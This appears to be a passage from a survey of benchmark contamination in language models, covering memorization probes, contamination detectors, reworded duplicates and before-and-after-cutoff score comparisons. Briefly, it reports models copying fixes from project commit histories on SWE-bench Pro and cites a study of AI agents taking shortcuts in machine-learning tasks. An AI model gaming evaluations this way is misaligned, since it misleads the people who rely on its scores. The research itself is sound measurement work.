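Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided that doubt by generating the problems themselves. They trained saved intermediate versions of OLMo 2 on new arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. One version, which started at 13.5%, gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs with random rewards, but four of those runs produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while no run exceeded 23% without the instruction.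 The best run overstates the typical result, but the training prompts contained no problem whose answer the model could have recalled.

The strongest evidence of memorization comes from studying the model's internals. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with uninformative rewards. They traced the gains on MATH-500 to a few middle layers and could strengthen or suppress them by rescaling parts of those layers. But they treated every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, so their experiments show where the gains arise without independently showing that the model retrieves memorized answers. They also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, which they attribute to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

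*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open. It notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanish on AIME 2025, as the memory explanation would predict, but that AIME is also much harder than MATH-500. A more decisive experiment would compare a randomly rewarded model's gain on MATH-500 with its gain on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. For now, Mao and colleagues' results show that random rewards can raise a score without any memorized answers, so a higher score after random rewards is poor evidence of contamination. The evidence that Qwen was exposed to MATH-500 comes from the truncated problems, so it does not depend on these gains.

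### Recovering the original fix to a bug

For SWE-bench Verified, testers can check whether a model recalls the programmers' original fix as well as the text of the task. OpenAI automated this test in its February 2026 audit. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task's ID and description, the original fix and the hidden tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details out of a target model, and it could vary the prompts and supply the first words of the target's reply. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 might reveal the fix to the target, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples it published.

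The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and OpenAI published an example from each. They are not equally convincing:

- Gemini received only the ID of a task from Django, the web framework. It identified the problem, a username check that accepts a trailing newline, and reproduced the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two search patterns. The ID contains no hint of this, so recall is the only plausible explanation.
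- GPT-5.2 received part of a Django task description, according to which the login code should not query the database when the username is missing. It reproduced the added condition exactly, including a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention. A programmer might add that check anyway.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the original fix consisted of deleting those lines. They belong to the old code, which the benchmark gives to every model, so the quotation shows exposure to Astropy's source code and not necessarily to the fix.

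OpenAI concludes that all the models had been exposed to at least some of the tasks and solutions. It does not report how many of the 500 tasks the probing succeeded on, so the audit gives no estimate of c, the share of familiar problems. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI also did not publish its labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot use them to rescore models on the remaining tasks.

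### Passing tests that demand an unstated name

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was a Django task whose hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. A programmer who understood the problem could call the parameter `update_only` or `allow_new` instead, but either name would fail the tests.

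A pass is unusually informative when the tests require a name that the task doesn't give, because skill helps a model write a working solution but not find that name. If ten names were equally natural, a model with no memory of Django's later code would pass about one such task in ten. Passing many of them is strong evidence of recall, though the model may be recalling Django's documentation or later code rather than the benchmark.

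The evidence is stronger when the name is harder to guess. The tests that import the unstated function `get_annotation` also import `get_visibility`, so a model could guess `get_annotation` from the project's naming style.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, as a replacement. Its probing had found contamination there too, but much rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. An automated review had found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones (27.4%), and software engineers had found 249 (34.1%). Many of these, like the `edit_only` task, have tests that enforce details the prompt leaves out.

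The best models already passed 80.3% of the public tasks by then, which seems high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. Some of the flaws make tasks easier, though, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That would put the highest score possible without recall between 76% and 85%. The top score falls inside that range, so it does not by itself show recall. However, Ganhotra quotes footnotes in which OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro.

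A model can also reproduce a fix by copying it instead of remembering it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Testers have to rule out such copying before they treat a matching fix as evidence that the model saw it in training.

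### Exposure without recitation

A model that fails a recitation test may still have been trained on the problem. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Given 60% of the text, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems, but the assistant version completed only 7.4%, not far above Llama3.1-8B. The later training left the earlier exposure in place but made the model less prone, or less able, to continue the text word for word.

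The result also depends on the format of the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems without a chat template and 20.2% with one, perhaps because the template presents the fragment as a complete question. Most closed models are available only as finished assistants and through a chat format, so their failure to recite problems is weak evidence that the problems were absent from their training data. The test can also miss exposure to reworded copies, since training on those doesn't teach a model the original wording.

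Likelihood-based detectors test for weaker signs of contamination than recitation. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and training on the text tends to raise those probabilities even if the model cannot recite it. The simplest detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the whole text. Another, called Min-K%, averages only the logarithms for the least probable tokens, on the assumption that a text the model was not trained on contains a few tokens with very low probabilities. Both detectors need access to token probabilities, and both can wrongly flag a predictable text as training data.

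Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tested such detectors on models with known training data. They measured how often a detector gave a dataset from the training corpus a higher score than one from outside it, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple average was right 75.7% of the time, Min-K% 78.5%, and their own method, CoDeC, 99.9%. CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset in front of a text and checks whether the model then gives the text a lower probability. The extra example usually helps if the dataset is unfamiliar, but tends to disrupt what the model has memorized if the dataset is familiar.

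However, CoDeC scores whole datasets, and a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training corpus. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not seen. The method detects familiarity with a kind of text, which may still be useful because models that assign higher probability to GSM8K problems also tend to have a larger drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k, a newly written equivalent.

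Detectors do worse on models trained to reason at length before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, contaminated such models and tried ten detectors on them. Some worked at first, but brief reinforcement learning weakened the detectors' signals while the models' scores stayed inflated. When the contamination came last, after the model had learned to reason, most detectors did little better than guessing.

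## Reworded copies and problems that share a solution

A reworded test problem in the training data can escape both the search for shared n-grams and the recitation test. To count such cases, researchers need a rule for when two differently worded problems are the same, and they disagree about what that rule should be.

### One problem in seven versions

The test set of MATH includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" There are 90 multiples of 11 up to 999 and 9 up to 99, so the answer is 90 − 9 = 81. The questions in the table are progressively less like this one. The notation ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down.

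| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11? | 81 |
| Paraphrased | How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11? | 81 |
| Translated | Combien d'entiers positifs à trois chiffres sont des multiples de 11 ? | 81 |
| New numbers | How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 13? | 69 |
| Same method, another story | A bus passes a stop every 7 minutes, starting 7 minutes after the depot opens. How many buses pass from minute 50 to minute 200? | 21 |
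| More general | Find a formula for the number of multiples of k from a to b. | ⌊b/k⌋ − ⌊(a − 1)/k⌋ |
| Same topic | What is the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 11? | 1 |

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports finding the paraphrase in MATH's own training set. A model trained on the paraphrase or the translation could simply learn the number 81. The next three versions do not contain that number, but they teach the method of counting the multiples up to the top of the range and subtracting those below the bottom. The remainder problem teaches very little that would help.

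A model can learn the solution to a math or coding problem from a text that shares almost none of its words or numbers, such as a problem about buses that is solved the same way. This hardly ever happens with facts that have to be looked up. A model can't work out when Emmy Noether was born from other mathematicians' birth years, so the corpus has to contain her birth year in some form.

A plain 13-gram search would miss even the verbatim version, which has only nine words. Researchers disagree about which altered copies count as contamination. Yang and colleagues count paraphrases and translations but leave open whether problems with changed numbers count. Their example is a pair of problems from GSM8K. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The solver must add the father's and brother's present ages (43 + 7 = 50).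 The training problem has the same structure, but Diane is 16, the birthday is her 30th, and the answer is 47. Xin's reviewers did not count such pairs as copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader definition. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from the test problem but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. The bus problem and the general formula would both count, but the remainder problem and exercises that cover only part of the test problem would not.

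Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, go further and count as contamination any text close enough in meaning to point toward the right answer. Their evidence is weak. Some models scored higher on combined, garbled versions of 100 multiple-choice questions than on a full version, which they attribute to fragments reactivating memories. But with 100 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so some of the many settings they tried could have beaten the full version by chance.

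### Training on reworded test problems

Yang and colleagues tested whether training on reworded test problems raises benchmark scores. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword the problems, then fine-tuned smaller models on the reworded versions. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B rose from 14.6% to 86.7% and Llama 2 13B from 28.7% to 95.3%. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 7B rose from 32.9% to 67.7% and CodeLlama 13B from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%. Models trained on the original test problems reached 100% on both benchmarks. Training on HumanEval programs translated into C raised scores less, to 45.7% and 48.2%.

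A 10-gram search found none of the reworded problems, but the procedure made this likely. If a detector still recognized a reworded version, the program had the language model write another. The result therefore shows that someone can easily evade the search on purpose, but it is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary paraphrase would evade it.

Yang and colleagues tested each model only on problems whose reworded copies it had trained on, so the scores combine memory of particular answers with anything the model learned about grade-school arithmetic or Python in general. Training on other GSM8K problems would presumably have produced part of the gain.

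To find reworded copies in real datasets, they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. For each test problem, they retrieved the training items with the closest lists and used GPT-4 to check whether any was a reworded copy. They found copies of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems (15.4%) in MathInstruct, a collection for fine-tuning, and of 79 (1.6%) in MATH's own training set. CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model, contained copies of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.8%). Some developers now run similar checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including those of MATH-500, GSM8K and AIME, to find exact matches in wording, near-duplicates and similar meanings.

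### Searching for solutions instead of problems

A programming corpus may contain the solution to a test problem without the problem itself. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) therefore searched two public corpora, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval. They compared each solution with the corpus code character by character and kept the 500 most similar passages. They then used Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses, to compare program structure, ignoring variable names and layout.

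They counted a solution as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score. In the Stack, 104 of the 500 MBPP test problems (20.8%) and 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems (18.9%) had solutions that met this standard, although the Stack's developers had already filtered out matching text for both benchmarks. In the Pile, 18 MBPP problems (3.6%) and 20 HumanEval problems (12.2%) did.

StarCoderBase-15.5B, a model trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with a match there and 33.8% of the rest. By the formula for score inflation, matches would account for 0.208 × (71.2 − 33.8), or about 7.8 points of its overall score of 41.6%. This assumes that the two groups are equally hard, which Riddell and colleagues checked with CodeGen-NL-16B, a model trained on the Pile, which contained solutions to only two of the 104 problems. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 and 19.6% of MBPP as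 a whole, so the matched problems seem to be harder than average, and 7.8 points may be an underestimate. The same check does not work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also had one in the Stack.

Searches for matching solutions can return false matches and miss real ones. Dolos gave a perfect similarity score to a function that counts the numbers at or below zero, although the reference solution counts those at or above zero. Riddell and colleagues searched for only one correct solution per problem, so they must have missed others. Even when a solution is in the training data, the model may not be able to use it. StarCoderBase failed to write a function that returns the closest whole number below n, although code like the one-line solution, n − 1, appeared at least ten times in its corpus. Such code usually appears without that description, so the model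 may never have learned to connect the two.

### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a much larger search on the same Olmo 3 data in which they found the ZebraLogic puzzles. For each test problem, they retrieved the 100 training items with the closest embeddings and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems. When they considered only the closest item, the shares fell to 90% for MBPP and 28.4% for Codeforces.

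They also had a language model sort 1,150 Codeforces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by how the two problems are related:

| Relation of the training item to the test problem | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another natural or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
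| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs restate the test problem in the same or another language. In most of the other pairs, the two problems share a method. These are shares of pairs, so they can't be used to calculate how many test problems would still have a duplicate under a stricter definition, but the number would probably be lower for Codeforces.

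Some pairs barely fit even the broad definition. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it with a training item where the task is to find the largest sum of any run of adjacent numbers in a list. If you replace each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1, the first problem becomes the second. But a model that has learned the algorithm for sums still has to find that replacement, which is arguably the harder step.

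The duplicates are related in different ways, which also helps explain why no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Filters that compare wording cannot be expected to recognize a shared algorithm. Removing every item with a shared algorithm would be drastic, because it would delete ordinary exercises from which a model learns to program.

Many duplicates probably did not come from a leak. In an intermediate draft of *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger and colleagues point out that people can independently write the same exercise. MBPP includes tasks such as flattening a nested list and removing the odd numbers from a list, which programming teachers have surely set many times.

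### How reliable the judge was

To measure Gemini's errors as a judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labeled a sample of pairs by hand and had Gemini label each pair ten times. On Codeforces, Gemini missed 30.4% of the duplicates in which the training problem was more general than the test problem. It wrongly counted as duplicates 4.3% of the pairs in which the training problem covered only part of the test problem, and none of the unrelated pairs. On MBPP, it missed 16.5% of the duplicates with a more general training problem and wrongly counted 4.5% of the unrelated pairs as duplicates.

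They conclude that their figures are underestimates. This is plausible for the number of duplicate pairs, but less so for the share of test problems with at least one duplicate, because one false alarm among a problem's 100 candidates is enough to count it as duplicated. Suppose an MBPP problem had no real duplicates, and the judge had a 4.5% chance of accepting each of 100 unrelated candidates. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or 99%.

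The real risk of false alarms was smaller, because Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check the pairs that the first judge had flagged. The 4.5% also comes from only 20 unrelated pairs. The 90% figure for MBPP is much less vulnerable to false alarms because it allows one candidate per problem. For Codeforces, the gap between 28.4% and 75.9% leaves more room for them, though the judge made few in the test.

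A real duplicate may also come with a wrong solution. In one of the Codeforces problems, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and the solver has to work out how many Alice eats. With one cake, the answer is 1 because Alice goes first, but the program in the training data returns 0. In another example, a C-style function for the volume of a sphere computes 4/3 with whole-number division, which gives 1, so its volumes are a quarter too small. A model that copied these programs would lose points, so researchers have to train models on duplicates to find out how much they help.

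### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. If the model improved only on the duplicated half, it had probably memorized particular problems, but if it improved on both halves, it had learned something about the benchmark in general. Its score on the related benchmark would show how far the learning carried over.

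They did this for MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each mystery is a long story with two suspects, and a careful reader can work out who the murderer is from the clues. A program had built each story from a tree of facts, so they could make duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, or from a tree with some unimportant facts changed. For the ZebraLogic puzzles, they reworded the text, shuffled the clues or swapped one category for another, such as colors for shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and generated different Python solutions.

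The table shows accuracy in percent. The related benchmarks are True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: new stories, some facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
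| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic: reworded, shuffled and replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: reworded, new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Results differed by benchmark. On MuSR, every kind of duplicate raised accuracy equally on both halves, by about 20 points. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped somewhat, reworded copies hardly helped, and the most heavily altered copies reduced accuracy by almost 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that these copies were too different from the test. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied problems, while reworded copies helped with both halves and raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points.

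Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that a model improves on new problems from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The MuSR results support the first part well, but the evidence for the second is much weaker, because two of the three related benchmarks could hardly have revealed a broader improvement. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, so those mysteries may be too hard for it. ARC-Challenge's multiple-choice science questions have little in common with grid puzzles. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents learn from experience, was designed with this problem in mind, since a lack of improvement does not show that an agent cannot learn if the training tasks are unrelated to the test tasks.

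Of the three related benchmarks, only HumanEval is both similar to the training material and not too hard for the model, and the model's score on it rose. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest in their draft that the reworded MBPP data was varied enough to require some real generalization. Alternatively, MBPP and HumanEval may share some simple exercises, in which case a reworded MBPP task could also duplicate a HumanEval problem. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their related benchmarks are imperfect and that a flat score is only weak evidence.

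They also fine-tuned on training items that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates. This barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. They infer that a shared topic alone does not produce the gains. For MuSR, however, the Olmo 3 data contained nothing like the murder mysteries, so even the closest items were not very similar. Newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test problem would have made a better comparison. If those had also raised the score by 20 points, the gain would have come from practice with this type of story rather than from duplicates.

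Some of the MuSR gain also came from the worked reasoning in the training examples. The fine-tuned model scored 86–87% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning and 81–83% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. If the model had only memorized who the murderer was, the quality of the reasoning would have mattered less.

### A run at an estimated natural rate

In those experiments the model trained almost entirely on duplicates. To find a more realistic proportion, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates of MBPP problems are in the Olmo 3 data. Among the 0.1% of training items closest to a given problem, about 40% were duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 training items overall. They consider this a conservative estimate. Added up over MBPP's 257 test tasks, however, it would mean that about a tenth of the training items duplicate some MBPP task, unless many of them duplicate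 several.

They then applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. They trained three models on this mixture for ten passes and compared them with models trained on the ordinary examples alone. On the 125 mysteries without duplicates, accuracy was 11.4 points higher for Olmo 3 7B (62.4% against 51.0%), 9.9 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B.

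The gain for Olmo 3 is less certain than the other two. After five passes, there was no gain on the mysteries without duplicates. After ten passes, part of the difference came from a decline in the comparison model, which fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen3 model trained on duplicates also improved modestly on True Detective, which is inconsistent with the idea that the gains stay within one benchmark.

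The experiment shows that a moderate number of duplicates can raise scores on problems that have no duplicates. It does not show that any published MuSR score is 10 points too high, because the Olmo 3 data contained no duplicates of MuSR. The duplicate rate comes from short Python exercises, which are far more common online than long murder mysteries with a hidden logical structure. Spiesberger and colleagues could not run the same comparison cleanly on MBPP, where duplicates are common, because Olmo 3 had already trained on duplicates of every problem.

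### Contamination or ordinary learning?

Yang and colleagues want developers to remove reworded test problems, because training on them distorts the score much as training on the originals does. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also counts near-duplicates between training and test data as a form of leakage. On this view, it doesn't matter whether someone copied the problem or invented it independently. People use a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar problems, and the prediction fails if the model has trained on versions of most of the benchmark's problems. As training corpora grow, they cover more of each benchmark, so scores could rise even if models became no better at unfamiliar problems.

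The opposite view is that using a known method on a new problem is a large part of what people mean by mathematical skill. A student who has counted the multiples of 13 and can then count the multiples of 11 has learned something, and a teacher wouldn't call the first exercise a leak. Benchmark designers often provide for this kind of learning by including training problems similar to the test problems, as MATH and GSM8K do. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), for example, fine-tuned models on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on its test problems. If a shared method counted as contamination, all results obtained this way would be contaminated.

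Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may want to cover all common tasks in training, and that the resulting models may be useful even if they generalize only narrowly. But they argue that developers who do this should say so openly, and that covering known tasks may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

Separating item familiarity from method familiarity resolves much of the disagreement. A model has item familiarity if it was trained on the test problem or a copy of it, and method familiarity if it was trained on other problems that use the same technique. A paraphrase or translation gives a model item familiarity, while the bus problem mainly gives it method familiarity, though Spiesberger and colleagues would call both duplicates. Score inflation has a clear meaning for paraphrases and translations because a developer could remove them, retrain the model and compare the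 scores. To remove method familiarity, the developer would have to delete everything that teaches how to count multiples, and the resulting model would be a poor baseline for judging the original's ability.

It therefore seems reasonable to treat reworded and translated test problems as contamination and shared methods as learning, though that learning may be narrow. A company that needs short Python functions can rely on a model trained on thousands of them, but the model's MBPP score is little evidence of whether it can help a mathematician with a problem that no known method solves, even if the developer has removed every paraphrase of the test problems from the training data.

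The training experiments roughly show how much each kind of familiarity contributes. Exact copies of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 points on the other, so most of the gain was specific to the copied problems. This agrees with *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, which attributes the gains from verbatim copies of MATH in pretraining to memorization. Reworded copies of MBPP helped both halves almost equally, raising accuracy by 8.7 points on the copied half and 7.2 on the other. In the run at the estimated natural rate, the duplicated mysteries gained 13 to 17 points and the others 10 to 11, so a mystery's own duplicates added only about 3 to 6 points. The rest came from practice on other mysteries of the same type.

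## Comparing scores on problems from before and after training

Dates can give evidence of exposure even when nobody outside the company can search the training corpus. A model cannot have trained on a contest problem first published after its training cutoff, the date when its corpus ends. If the model does much better on problems from before the cutoff than on later ones, exposure to the older problems may be the reason. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) cites an early example from the engineer Horace He, who reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten very easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

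Such a time-split comparison measures a gap with several possible sources:

old score − new score = difference in difficulty + inflation on old problems − inflation on new problems

The difference in difficulty is the gap there would be between the model's scores if it had not been trained on any of the problems. The measured gap equals the inflation on the old problems only if the other two terms are zero, which requires three assumptions.

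First, the stated cutoff has to be right. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had trained on a small amount of text from after its official cutoff, and some developers publish no cutoff. Second, the new problems have to be new in substance as well as in date. If either assumption fails, the training data may include some of the "new" problems, which raises the new score and hides part of the effect. The third and most troublesome assumption is that the old and new problems are equally hard, as in the earlier comparison of familiar and unfamiliar problems.

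Even a sound comparison detects mainly item familiarity, since method familiarity helps with old and new problems alike.

### Popular problems before and after GPT-4's cutoff

Roberts and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both with a cutoff of September 2021, did better on problems mentioned more often on GitHub, a pattern that harder new problems alone would not produce. They collected 8,116 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and 837 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem's name or number, and their analysis allowed for the difficulty rating on each site.

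The table gives their results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds of passing a test are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. A ratio of 1.045 means the odds rise by 4.5% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions, and a ratio of 1 means mentions make no difference.

| Problems | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
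|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| Codeforces | GPT-3.5 | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| Project Euler | GPT-4 | 1.478 (1.206–1.749) | no problem solved |
| Project Euler | GPT-3.5 | 1.277 (0.986–1.567) | no problem solved |

Popularity on GitHub predicted GPT-4's success on Codeforces problems from before the training cutoff but had no visible relation to its success on later ones. This is stronger evidence of exposure than a drop in the average score, which could occur because the new problems were harder. If popularity helped for some other reason, such as popular problems being easier in ways that the difficulty ratings miss, it should predict success on both sides of the cutoff, even if the new problems were harder overall. Exposure would explain the difference, because having many copies on GitHub makes a problem more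 likely to be in the training corpus only if those copies existed when OpenAI collected the data.

The effect on Codeforces is small. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 100 times as many mentions has about 22% higher odds of being solved, enough to raise a 50% pass rate to 55%. This does not estimate total inflation, because the less popular problems may also have been in the corpus.

The other three rows are weaker evidence. For GPT-3.5 on Codeforces, the interval after the cutoff includes 1.025, the estimate from before it, so the link may not have changed. On Project Euler, neither model solved any problems from after the cutoff, so popularity could not have predicted success there, and GPT-3.5's link before the cutoff was not statistically significant. The Project Euler scores still suggest contamination for another reason. The models had to state the final number without writing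 or running a program, which is very hard for many of these puzzles unless the answer was in the model's training data.

Even the GPT-4 result is probably less certain than its narrow intervals suggest. The regression treats every test of a program as an independent trial, and some problems have more than 500 tests. But a program with a wrong algorithm tends to fail many of them together, so the data contain less information than the number of tests implies. Newer problems also had less than two years to collect mentions, so the count may be a poorer measure of their popularity. Roberts and colleagues say they cannot rule out a hidden factor that affects both exposure and performance.

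They also asked the models to give a problem's title from its number. A problem's popularity made no difference to how well the models did this, before or after the cutoff. That is a little surprising, because popularity here means how often those titles and numbers appear on GitHub. The models may have learned from the solutions in the repositories without learning which number belonged to which title.

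### A drop on LeetCode but not on AtCoder

Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench, the set of programming problems labeled by publication date, partly to make it easy to compare scores on problems from before and after a model's training. In their original tests, the score of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, just before the model's release. The pretrained version of the model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May but almost none from September. GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, which matches its stated training cutoff.

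The set has 235 LeetCode problems over 13 months, or about 18 a month, so monthly scores are noisy. But a drop from a 60% success rate to nearly zero on 18 problems would hardly ever happen by chance.

A sudden rise in difficulty is also unlikely, because GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change in score from month to month on the same problems. GPT-4-Turbo is a particularly useful control because its cutoff was April 2023, so every problem in the set was new to it. If the September problems had been much harder, its score should have fallen too. This assumes that problems that are hard for one model are hard for another, but that is easier to accept than the assumption that two sets of problems are equally hard.

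The drop occurred mainly on LeetCode problems. Scores on AtCoder problems from the same range of dates were fairly stable. The DeepSeek corpus may have contained many LeetCode solutions but few from AtCoder. A cutoff therefore does not divide problems neatly into seen and unseen, since text from before the cutoff may never have entered the corpus.

### Using human scores to adjust for difficulty

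Students' scores on mathematics contests are another possible control. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME and HMMT, and used the distribution of human scores to correct for changes in difficulty.

The correction matches contestants from different years by rank. Suppose the student who did better than 90% of the others solved 50% of the problems in 2025, and the student at the same rank in 2024 solved 60%. A model that also solved 50% of the 2025 problems should then solve about 60% of the 2024 ones. If it solves 75%, its score is 15 percentage points higher than expected, and exposure to the 2024 problems in training may explain the excess.

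Many models were 10 to 20 points above the line on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above it. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, which Balunovic and colleagues attribute to HMMT being less well known and less likely to enter training datasets. The AIME result agrees with the recitation tests, in which another Alibaba model completed some AIME 2024 problems word for word.

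The human line corrects for difficulty only if changes in difficulty affect students and models equally, which is doubtful. The models that Balunovic and colleagues tested on the 2025 contests averaged 69% accuracy in number theory and 49% in combinatorics. If organizers replaced five combinatorics problems out of 30 with number theory problems, the average model's score might rise by about 3 points (5/30 × 20), even if students found the two contests equally hard. Such a change could explain part of a 10-point gap but could hardly explain a 40-point one.

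Some of the gap may also come from developers selecting models by their AIME 2024 scores, without training on the problems. AIME 2024 was a popular test for reasoning models, and a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one that happens to do well on those 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues count such selection as a form of contamination. It also makes the published score misleading, but it does not show that the problems were in the corpus.

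Exposure to contest problems can closely follow the contest's date, as in *DAPO*, a set of math problems for reinforcement learning. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) removed all AIME problems that overlapped with *DAPO* or with the validation set used to check progress during development. This left two of the 30 problems from 2022, four of the 30 from 2023, and all 60 from 2024 and 2025. The 2022 and 2023 contests are therefore almost useless as tests for a model fine-tuned on *DAPO*, whatever its original training cutoff.

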